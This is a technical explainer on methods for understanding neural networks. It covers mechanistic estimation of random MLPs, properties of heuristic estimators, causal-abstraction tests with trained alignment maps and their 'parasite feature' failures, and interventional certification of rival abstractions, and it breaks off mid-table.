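- The weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance $2/n$, and the error is an average over those draws.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, although the researchers expect the result to extend to it.
- The target $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

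It guarantees nothing about any particular width, so Wu and colleagues also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, comparing its estimates with averages from about 17 billion samples. With four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

The algorithms' advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. The gain was around 1,000 with two hidden layers, but with eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithms' mean squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. The error of sampling does not grow with depth. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations instead of time, and the unoptimised programs often took longer than sampling, according to the Alignment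 Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd have launched a public competition to improve the estimates for random networks.

### Trained and adversarial networks

All these results concern random weights, and training can make the omitted cumulants important. Consider three values $A$, $B$ and $C$, each equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$, where $C = AB$. Every mean and covariance is the same as if the three were independent. A neuron that activates only when all three equal $1$ would be active an eighth of the time if they were independent, but here it is active a quarter of the time. A program that uses only means and covariances cannot distinguish this case from independence. With more variables, the dependence can affect only cumulants above any fixed order.

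Random weights are unlikely to produce and exploit such a pattern, but training may do so if that reduces the loss. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a similar reason for not expecting cumulant propagation to work even on a two-layer network with only the second layer trained. The program would still return a number for a trained network, and a reader could not tell from that number that the theorem no longer applied.

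The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to give the estimator *advice* about which dependencies to track, and to collect this advice by watching the network train. Watching may be necessary if someone has designed the weights to mislead. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers believe it is possible to obfuscate a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. The finished weights of a network obfuscated this way would not help an estimator. The same account acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice. Accurate estimates for trained and adversarially chosen networks remain an open problem.

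### Estimates about estimates

Without a proof, we need some other reason to trust an estimator's output. Christiano and colleagues propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised the estimate.

They express this principle as two properties. *Iterated estimation* requires that, whenever $\Pi'$ is a subset of the arguments in $\Pi$,

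$$\mathbb{G}(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi') = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

In the digit example, the estimate is 90.5 after the proof for $\sqrt{101}$. If the estimator must then predict its estimate after the proof for $\sqrt{102}$, it should return 90.5 again. The next proof will probably change the estimate, but the expected change should be zero.

*Error orthogonality* extends this to errors that another estimate might predict. Take any expressions $X$ and $Y$, and any subsets $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ of $\Pi$. Let $e = Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$ be the error in the estimate of $Y$, and let $\hat{x} = \mathbb{G}(X \mid \Pi_1)$ be the estimate of $X$. The property requires that

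$$\mathbb{G}(e\,\hat{x} \mid \Pi_2) = 0.$$

Let $X$ be the sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$, and let $\Pi$ and $\Pi_1$ both contain the proof of its value. Before reading the proof, the estimator doesn't know whether the digit will be high or low. After reading it, the estimator has already included the digit in its estimate of the sum $Y$, so a high digit is no reason to expect that estimate to be too low. If the estimate of $X$ were correlated with the error in the estimate of $Y$, adding some multiple of the estimate of $X$ would improve the estimate of $Y$.

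### Consistent but wrong

An estimator can satisfy both properties and still be useless. Suppose it ignores every argument, so that $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) = g(Y)$ whatever $\Pi$ contains. Let $g$ be linear and leave constants unchanged, and let it treat its own estimates as the constants they are. Iterated estimation then holds because

$$g(g(Y)) = g(Y).$$

Error orthogonality holds because $g(X)$ is also a constant, which linearity allows us to take outside:

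$$g\big((Y - g(Y)) \cdot g(X)\big) = g(X)\,\big(g(Y) - g(Y)\big) = 0.$$

For example, $g$ could assign the value 9 to every unknown digit. It would estimate the sum of the twenty digits as 180, and would still return 180 when given proofs that the sum is 78. It would correctly predict that further arguments will not change its estimate, because it returns 180 whatever arguments it is given.

Christiano and colleagues discuss another requirement, which they call respect for proofs, that would rule out this estimator. Given a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate must be at least zero. Together with linearity, a proof that the sum was below 100 would force the estimate below 100. But the requirement only helps when someone has a proof, and heuristic estimates are most useful when nobody does.

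They also worry that an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat" if it recognised questions about its own estimates and gave the required answer as a special case. They leave open whether linearity and respect for proofs would prevent this.

Selective arguments can also distort an estimate. If $Y$ is a sum and an argument computes all the positive terms but none of the negative ones, the estimate may be far too high even though every step is correct. Penalising an argument for each computation it contains would favour short explanations over long lists of selected terms. Christiano and colleagues note that this penalty would help people search for better arguments but would not stop misleading ones from distorting the estimate.

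### Testing the average error

The same researchers also consider tests that compare estimates with true values. They choose a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of expressions and a second quantity $X$, and call an estimator $f$ *X-accurate* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0.$$

If $X = 1$, the test checks whether the average error is zero. If $X$ is the estimate itself, the test checks whether large estimates tend to be wrong in a particular direction, and an estimator that passes is *self-accurate*. These tests replace the outer estimate in the two self-consistency properties with a real average, so an estimator can no longer pass just by being self-consistent. The estimator that assigns 9 to every digit would fail the first test, because the true sum averages about 90 over many groups of twenty square roots, and its estimate of 180 would be about 90 too high.

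An estimate can pass both tests and still be imprecise. Suppose $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. An estimator that always returns 0 passes both tests, but its typical error is about 3.6. An estimator that returns $3c_2$ also passes both, and its typical error is 2. A test with $X = c_1$ would show that the second estimator leaves out $c_1$, but someone has to think of that test.

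Christiano and colleagues reject accuracy as a substitute for their original properties, though they have no alternative that satisfies them. They think its greatest limitation may be that the choice of $\mathcal{D}$ seems arbitrary. Accuracy can also be hard to achieve. Finding the weights that accurately combine two estimates can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, even for a simple problem about products of Gaussian variables. In another problem, an accurate combination of three estimates was sometimes negative even though the quantity being estimated could not be negative.

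### Comparison with sampling

ARC now judges its estimators against sampling. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network architecture has an estimator that, given a short explanation of the network's structure, is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC does not define formally. Roughly, its estimates must not rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits, the initial estimate of its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator without a structural explanation should return only $100/2^n$.

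The principle has some support in problems without learned parameters. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) develops methods that compete with sampling on several random problems, including counting the solutions to random logical formulas. A stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always achieve a logarithmic speedup over sampling, is false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, according to *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026).

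Samples provide an independent check on the estimate, because cumulant propagation never runs the network and the samples don't depend on its approximations. If the average of many random runs is far from the estimate, the estimate is wrong. But confirming an estimate to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs for an output with variance 1, and those runs alone would have given an equally good answer. The 17 billion samples that Wu and colleagues used far exceeded the compute budget of any of their algorithms. When such a check takes too much compute, people have to judge the estimate by the method's record with similar networks.

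The explanation given to the estimator could simply state the answer, so the Alignment Research Center requires one explanation to serve for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The Center does not require the estimator to verify the explanation, and argues that a guarantee averaged over training runs is enough. Such a guarantee may satisfy a developer who controls the training. But an outsider who receives one network and one explanation would have to trust whoever produced them, so the estimate would not be a certificate.

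### Rare events

ARC is especially interested in failures that are too rare to find by sampling. An event with probability $p$ takes about $1/p$ runs to observe once. To test whether their method could do better than sampling, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their four-layer networks with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3.

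The method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities around 2 in a million, which is 100 times lower than that many samples can usefully measure. It still beat the alternatives at probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero. This is good evidence that the weights can reveal rare behaviour that ordinary sampling would miss, though again only in random networks.

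The Alignment Research Center illustrates the potential gain with a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure therefore has a probability of $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing the failure directly would take about $10^{18}$.

But if a shared cause makes the other two conditions hold one time in 100 when the first holds, the failure has a probability of about $10^{-8}$, ten billion times the estimate. Three million runs would have only about a 3% chance of including such a failure, so the samples would probably not reveal that the independence assumption was wrong.

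## Causal abstractions found by a trained alignment map

A test for causal abstraction, unlike cumulant propagation, has to run the network many times, with some internal values taken from one input and the rest from another. The network *implements* an algorithm if every such swap changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Usually a person proposes the algorithm, which is the abstraction, and a program looks for it in the network.

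*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this task computes two intermediate variables, $B_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $B_2$ for whether the second does, and answers yes if $B_1 = B_2$.

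### A worked swap

The following network, adapted from theirs, solves the task when each item is 0 or 1. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. The second pair determines $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way. With $a = h_1 + h_2$ and $b = h_3 + h_4$, the later layers calculate

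$$y = \text{ReLU}(|a - b| - 0.99a - 0.99b),$$

where 0 means yes and a positive number means no.

| Run | Items | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source input | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source | | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm predicts yes for the last run because the items in the source's first pair differ, and so do the items in the base's second pair. The network also outputs yes, although it outputs no for both original inputs.

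### Training a map to find the variables

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose two neurons store $u = a + b$ and $v = a - b$ instead of $a$ and $b$. For the inputs above, the base state $(u, v)$ is $(1, -1)$ and the source state is $(1, 1)$. Taking $a$ from the source and $b$ from the base should give $(2, 0)$. But swapping $u$ changes nothing, and swapping $v$ turns the base state into the source state. A program has to convert the state back to $a$ and $b$ before swapping.

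An *alignment map* $\phi$ is an invertible function that does this conversion. The program applies $\phi$ to both states, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to get a state that the network can continue from. *Distributed alignment search* learns the map from examples. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe the usual version, in which the map is a rotation. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source states, the state after the swap is

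$$h' = h_b + R^\top(R h_s - R h_b),$$

where the rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the part of the state to swap. The program leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. People choose the algorithm, the layer and the number of dimensions.

The standard score is *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps in a test set $D$ after which the network $N$ and the algorithm $A$ give the same output:

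$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{s \to b}(b) = A_{s \to b}(b)\big].$$

### Evidence that is also the training target

Training the map introduces circularity, because it pushes the map towards agreement between network and algorithm, and the score then measures that agreement. A high score could mean that the network already represented the variable, or that the map learned to put the network into whatever state produces the predicted answer. Testing on new pairs of inputs guards against a map that has memorised the training pairs, but not against one that performs the algorithm's computation itself.

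A perfect score can also be uninformative when the algorithm specifies little about how the model works. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. An algorithm whose only internal variable was the final total scored 100% at every layer, but it doesn't specify how the model reaches that total. Algorithms that first added two of the numbers matched the model only partly in the middle layers. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report a hypothesis's *strength*, the share of inputs for which it includes an intermediate step. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, assigning different algorithms to different inputs covered 88% of them with a perfect score, while each algorithm alone covered less than half.

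### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the score means nothing if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
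- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof constructs a map that runs the algorithm. Because only countably many states can arise at a given layer, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, the map can make every coordinate a label that identifies the entire state. Each coordinate then contains enough information to compute any of the algorithm's variables.

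In an ordinary run, all the coordinates identify the same state and the inverse map restores it, so the network behaves normally. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. That combination never arises in an ordinary run, so the inverse map can send it anywhere. In the proof, the map sends it to an unused state from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. For the swap in the worked example, the map would contain an entry that leads to yes, whether or not the network compares items in pairs.

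This map is effectively an infinite lookup table and needs numbers of unlimited precision. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting and don't guarantee that training could find it, so the practical danger depends on what trained maps can do.

### Random networks that pass

Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with more powerful maps made from reversible neural networks. They first trained a small three-layer network on the task with two pairs. When they used rotations, the scores for two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, as an earlier study had also found. The drop disappeared with reversible networks, so it depended on the choice of map. The most powerful map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

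They then studied the name task, also called indirect object identification, in which the model should supply whichever of two names has appeared only once. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second. They tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With random weights, models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training.

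The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these random networks. The experiments therefore suggest that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. But an algorithm that copies the first item into a variable scored only about 50% with every kind of map, although that item seemed to be recoverable from the network's state. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to a map that was still too weak.

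### Generalisation, complexity and linearity

The test pairs in the name task were new but used names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. This is good evidence that the map had learned facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable. A test on unfamiliar inputs is therefore much more informative than one on new pairs of familiar inputs.

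Another response is to penalise the map for its complexity. Researchers had already debated this for *probes*, small classifiers that try to read a variable from a network's internal state. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the network. Researchers tried subtracting what a probe could memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the length of the probe's description, but Sutter and colleagues report that they never settled the question. Nothing in the network determines how much accuracy should count against complexity when setting a penalty.

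The most common response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the name task, the linear map's score rose along with the largest model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear map's score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

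A search limited to linear maps could also miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, though in 2025 they knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

### An inert neuron that seems to control a verb

Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with an English language model in which one direction of the internal state controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They then imagine adding a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it does not change the model's outputs.

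Now consider an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Suppose that both subjects in the table below give the state a coordinate of −0.4 along the number direction, and that the model writes "are" whenever this coordinate is positive. The alignment map is a rotation that picks out the direction halfway between the gender neuron and the number direction.

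| Run | Gender neuron | Number direction | Next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.4 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −0.4 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | +0.6 | are |

The two original states differ by 2 on the gender neuron and by 0 in the number direction, so they differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along the halfway direction. Moving the base state by $\sqrt{2}$ in that direction adds 1 to both coordinates, which is enough to make the verb plural.

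The swap changes the verb as the absurd algorithm predicts, although gender has no influence on verb number anywhere in the model. The gender information comes from the neuron, the effect on the verb comes from the number direction, and only the map connects them. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature*. An ordinary run would show that this algorithm is wrong, because the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". A wrong algorithm that gives the right answer in ordinary runs would be harder to detect.

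### When a linear map can do this

When a linear map swaps one coordinate, the new state is

$$h' = h_b + \langle r, h_s - h_b \rangle\, w.$$

The map reads the difference between the two inputs along $r$ and writes it into the base state along $w$. A rotation must use the same direction for both, but other linear maps can use different directions and make the written change larger.

Suppose the reading direction separates two groups of inputs, such as masculine and feminine subjects, and is perpendicular to a direction that steers the output. Let $D$ be the smallest distance between the groups along the reading direction and $S$ the largest distance within a group. Let $P$ be a push along the steering direction that is large enough to change the output from any starting state, and let $m$ be a limit below which a push never changes it. If the map multiplies differences by $\lambda$, it passes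 every test when $\lambda D > P$ and $\lambda S < m$. Such a $\lambda$ exists whenever

$$\frac{P}{D} < \frac{m}{S}.$$

This is the main condition in Sutter and colleagues' theorem for linear maps, simplified to perpendicular directions. It does not depend on whether the model ever uses the two directions together. With rotations, $\lambda$ cannot be chosen freely, so Sutter and colleagues prove a separate theorem for them with stricter conditions. One is that $D/2$ must exceed $P$, which the example meets because $D/2$ is 1 and a push of just over 0.4 is enough.

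### Parasite features in trained models

Sutter and colleagues looked for such features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the state and then applies a linear adjustment to two dimensions. They trained maps for the absurd agreement rule in Pythia-1B and tested them on 50 new pairs of sentences. Swapping the subject's gender affected the verb strongly, and more than it did with plain rotations.

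They repeated the test on Qwen2-1.5B and GPT-2 Medium. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map typically multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17, and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation multiplied them by about 13, slightly more than the flexible map did. A plain rotation was therefore enough to make a nonsensical rule look causal.

A more plausible hypothesis is that language models carry the one when they add. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of two-digit sums correctly, and a benchmark for interpretability methods includes a carry variable as a plausible part of how it does so. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the model's answer to the base from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a variable that did this, but the more flexible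 map found one.

Sutter and colleagues then trained maps on deliberately wrong targets, in which the same carry signal changed the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. A carry from the ones column adds 10, so none of these targets could be a real carry variable. Every map reached at least 96.6% accuracy. The success of the map for 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable in this form.

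They also removed the two dimensions that the map for 10 had found. The model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model evidently did not need those dimensions much, though other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a part that is removed. The result also does not rule out a carry variable, since the model could store one non-linearly.

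A fourth task tested whether unfamiliar words would expose a parasite. Llama read a sentence such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged its sentiment. The map learned to detect whether the subject was food or entertainment and to use this to steer the judgment. On nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, swapping the topic made the target judgment about 37 times more probable relative to the other one. This linear map thus passed the kind of test that had exposed the powerful map in the name task.

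### Interpretability illusions and unused directions

Makelov and colleagues described a similar problem in 2024 and called it an *interpretability illusion*. Their example combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs but cannot affect the output with a dormant direction that can affect the output but doesn't vary between the inputs. Swapping values along a line between the two activates the dormant direction and changes the output.

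In a reply, another group argued that using a direction with no effect on the output is not an error in itself. A network may store a real variable along a direction that lies partly in the space that later layers don't use. Swapping that variable would also change some unused values, so banning such swaps could rule out real variables.

Parasite features avoid this objection because the model may use both directions. The direction that distinguishes food from entertainment, for example, may well matter when the model answers other questions. Sutter and colleagues object instead to joining two directions that the model uses independently. This seems the better criterion, but it is harder to apply because they define "causally independent" only informally. They suggest two signs, either of which is sufficient for independence. The first is that moving along the first direction does not change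 where the second one alters the output, which a program can measure. The second is that the two concepts are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are in English. Judging this requires knowledge of the subject.

### What counts as implementation

Philosophers debated a version of this problem long before distributed alignment search. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from a system's physical states to the computation's states, implementation is trivial. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument, because it shows that every suitable network implements every algorithm even under causal requirements like these.

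They answer that whether a system implements an algorithm always depends on which class of translations is allowed. Their example is a circuit for the task with two pairs. It stores whether the first pair matches, $D_1$, and calculates the final answer, $D_2$, directly from all four items. It never stores whether the second pair matches, but $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal exactly when it does, so a translation can define $B_2$ as whether they are equal. Under this translation, the circuit implements the original algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$.

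Geiger and colleagues accept even unrestricted translations as implementation in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the system through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such implementation explains the system's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child solves the task by comparing two relations, they should also be able to solve it with arrows in place of faces. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

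In the experiments, the map for the sentiment task gives control over the model's answer but doesn't explain it, because the map's algorithm wrongly predicts that the model will call an impressive breakfast bad. The addition algorithm is harder to judge by its predictions. Like any correct method of adding, it predicts the correct total for every sum, so only the model's rare errors or its behaviour on unusual sums could be evidence for or against it.

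### Can the model's own data justify the restriction?

The model's data can show that a class of maps is too permissive. If maps in the class can also align the algorithm with a random network, or align the model with a wrong algorithm in which a carry is worth 3, a high score within that class is weak evidence that the model implements the original algorithm. A program could run both checks automatically if it had wrong algorithms to test. Researchers use a similar random-network control for written explanations.

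The data cannot establish the right class of maps in the same way. Choosing linear maps because they score well would rely on the same score that restricting the class is supposed to make trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues (2025) ask what researchers can learn about how networks encode information if their methods already assume an answer. Exact agreement under swaps is not a reason to prefer the network's original coordinates either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction still holds when an invertible function re-expresses the network's variables.

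*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each of the algorithm's variables a separate part of the system, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It acknowledges that these steps only reduce the problem.

A high score is therefore evidence that a map of a stated kind can be used to control the network as the algorithm predicts, on inputs like those tested. Concluding that the network itself uses the algorithm requires other evidence to justify the choice of maps, such as showing that the network fails at the task when the supposed variable is removed.

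Even a well-chosen class of maps may not single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect matches in a tiny XOR network without using a trained map. Choosing between algorithms that all pass requires interventions for which their predictions differ.

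## Certificates from interventions that separate rival abstractions

Several abstractions can fit all the observations of a target model but predict different outputs under intervention. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing among them, called Interventional Separation Selection (ISS). ISS starts with every candidate abstraction that fits the observations and searches for an intervention on which at least two of them predict different outputs. It runs that intervention on the target model, discards the candidates that predicted the wrong output, and repeats. It stops when the remaining candidates predict the same output for every permitted intervention within a cost limit.

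### An example with four candidates

Suppose a network takes an image of one digit in red or green ink and outputs 0 or 1. An auditor has only seen it process small green digits, for which it outputs 0, and large red ones, for which it outputs 1. (A digit is large if it is at least 5.) Four rules fit these observations:

| The network outputs 1 if the digit is | Small green (observed) | Large red (observed) | Large green | Small red |
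|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| large and red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| large or red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An intervention's distance is how far it departs from an observed image. Suppose the auditor starts with a red 7. Recolouring it green adds 1 to the distance, and so does swapping the digit for a 2. The distance limit is 2, so the permitted interventions produce a green 7, a red 2 and a green 2.

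ISS begins with an intervention that takes little compute and for which the candidate rules predict different outputs, such as the green 7. If the network outputs 0, ISS discards "large" and "large or red". It then runs the red 2, for which the two remaining rules predict different outputs. If the network outputs 1, ISS discards "large and red", leaving only "red". ISS never runs the green 2, because all four rules predict 0 for it.

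ISS doesn't have to reduce the candidates to one. If swapping the digit cost 3, only the recolouring would be within the limit, and ISS would stop after one intervention with two candidates left, "red" and "large and red". These are different explanations of the network, but they agree on everything the certificate covers.

### Why observation cannot settle the matter

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that no method could choose between such candidates reliably from observations alone. Let $V_0$ be the set of candidates that fit the observations, and let $d(P, P')$ be the share of permitted interventions on which $P$ and $P'$ predict different outputs. If a program sees only the observations and reports an abstraction $\hat{P}$, then

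$$\max_{P^* \in V_0} \mathbb{E}\big[d(\hat{P}, P^*)\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{P, P' \in V_0} d(P, P').$$

To see why, take the two candidates $P$ and $P'$ that disagree most. Both fit the observations, so the program receives the same data whichever is true, and its reports have the same distribution in both cases. Wherever $P$ and $P'$ disagree, any report must disagree with at least one of them. The report's error rates against the two candidates therefore add up to at least $d(P, P')$, so at least one of these error rates is $d(P, P')/2$ or more.

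In the example, "large" and "red" disagree on two of the three permitted interventions, so no observer can guarantee an average error rate below one third. A program can achieve that rate by picking one of the four rules at random. Always reporting the same rule could give an error rate of two thirds, because one of the other rules disagrees with it on two of the three interventions.

The limit depends on which kinds of input the observations include, not on the number of observations. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on up to 60,000 images in which large digits were always reddish and small ones greenish. The classifiers made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the classifiers departed from the intended size rule on 26% of the edits, about as often as a pure colour rule would. When one digit in ten had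 a random hue during training, this figure fell to 3%, because the training images then included some of the missing combinations of size and colour.

### A stopping condition that does not require the truth

Suppose one of the initial candidates matches the target model on every permitted intervention. ISS never discards this candidate, because it always predicts the model's output correctly. Each intervention eliminates at least one other candidate, so ISS must eventually stop if the initial list is finite. The remaining candidates then agree with one another on every intervention within the cost limit. Since the matching candidate is among them, they all agree with the target model on those interventions too.

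The stopping condition for ISS compares the surviving candidates only with each other, so anyone can check it by calculating their predictions, without knowing which candidate is true. Among methods that learn an abstraction from a model's answers, ISS comes closest to self-certification. L* needs a teacher to confirm that its automaton is correct. The partition method for recurrent networks also stops when two abstractions agree, but both may be wrong. ISS can rely on agreement only because it assumes that the true abstraction is among the candidates.

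The guarantee doesn't depend on how ISS chooses its interventions. A program that picks at random among the interventions that separate candidates will also issue correct certificates, though usually less efficiently. An auditor who distrusts the program can therefore repeat the recorded interventions, redo the eliminations and test the surviving candidates for disagreement. The test must cover all of them, because a sample might omit the true one.

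With yes-or-no outputs, each answer can at best halve the number of candidates. If the candidates fall into $C$ groups that behave differently within the limit, any method needs at least $\log_2 C$ interventions, rounded up, in the worst case. Separating the four rules in the example takes two interventions.

Noise in the observations could make the true candidate look wrong. ISS can allow for this by also keeping candidates that fit slightly worse than the best one. The certificate then holds with a probability that the user chooses.

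### The coloured-digit study

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested ISS on 18 small networks that take three handwritten digits as input. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two digits if it is small and the right one if it is large. The network should output 1 if the selected digit is large. For example, if the digits are 7, 2 and 9, the 7 selects the 9, so the correct output is 1.

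Each digit also had a hue between 0 (green) and 1 (red). The auditor's log contained 3,000 images, in which large digits had hues of at least 0.75 and small digits had hues of at most 0.25. Some of the networks had learned to use hue instead of shape. These networks were right on all the held-out images of this kind, but the intended size rule mispredicted the results of 32% of the interventions on these networks with a cost of up to 1.

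Each network processed every digit separately and summarised it in a single neuron. The researchers gave ISS this structure and left open how each neuron's value depended on size and hue. A candidate consisted of 72 such values, and the log fixed only three of them. Because there were infinitely many candidates, ISS used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to decide whether any two surviving candidates could still differ by more than 0.05 in the output probability.

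Recolouring a digit had a cost equal to the change in hue, and swapping it for a digit of the other size had a cost of 1. With a cost limit of 0.5, ISS ran an average of 13.6 interventions per image, out of about 212 permitted, on the 15 networks that had the structure the researchers assumed. Choosing interventions at random, without looking for disagreement, had more than eight times the cost before the same stopping condition held.

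The true candidate was in the initial set for 96% of the 150 images. For those images, ISS and two random ways of choosing interventions issued 1,728 certificates. The researchers checked each certificate by running every intervention it covered, and found no errors. The runs reused the same images with different cost limits and sets of interventions, so the certificates are not independent trials. The theorem guarantees this result, so the experiment is mainly evidence that the software implements the procedure correctly.

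For the other 4% of images, the network's response to at least one digit fell outside the range the researchers had estimated from the log. Of the certificates issued for these images, 12% were void, and the stopping condition did not detect this.

A simpler version with pure red and green ink had 64 candidates. When an intervention could change up to two features of the image, ISS never needed more than six interventions, which is the theoretical minimum. The researchers trained 20 of these networks to follow known rules. For about 2% of the images, a network did not follow its rule, and the certificate matched the network's behaviour rather than the rule.

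### An error that every candidate shares

The remaining three networks did not have the structure on which the candidates were based. In the one-digit example, this would happen if one neuron responded to size while the output depended on colour through a separate path. All four candidates would be wrong, because in each of them the output copies that neuron. But if size and colour were perfectly correlated in the observed images, the neuron would always match the output there and appear to encode it.

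Suppose the auditor can also set the neuron to 0. For the red 7, all four candidates predict that this will change the output from 1 to 0. Because they agree, the intervention can't separate them, and ISS skips it. ISS tests the green 7 and the red 2 as before, keeps "red", and stops. But the real network doesn't use the neuron and would still output 1, so the certificate is invalid.

In each of the three networks, another part of the network read the pointer and selected a digit, bypassing the neuron for the pointer. The table shows the results. In the first four rows, about 1% of the void certificates came from images whose true candidate was missing.

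| Networks | Permitted interventions | Cost limit | Interventions run, out of those permitted | Void certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 with the assumed structure | image edits | 0.5 | 13.6 of 212 | 1% |
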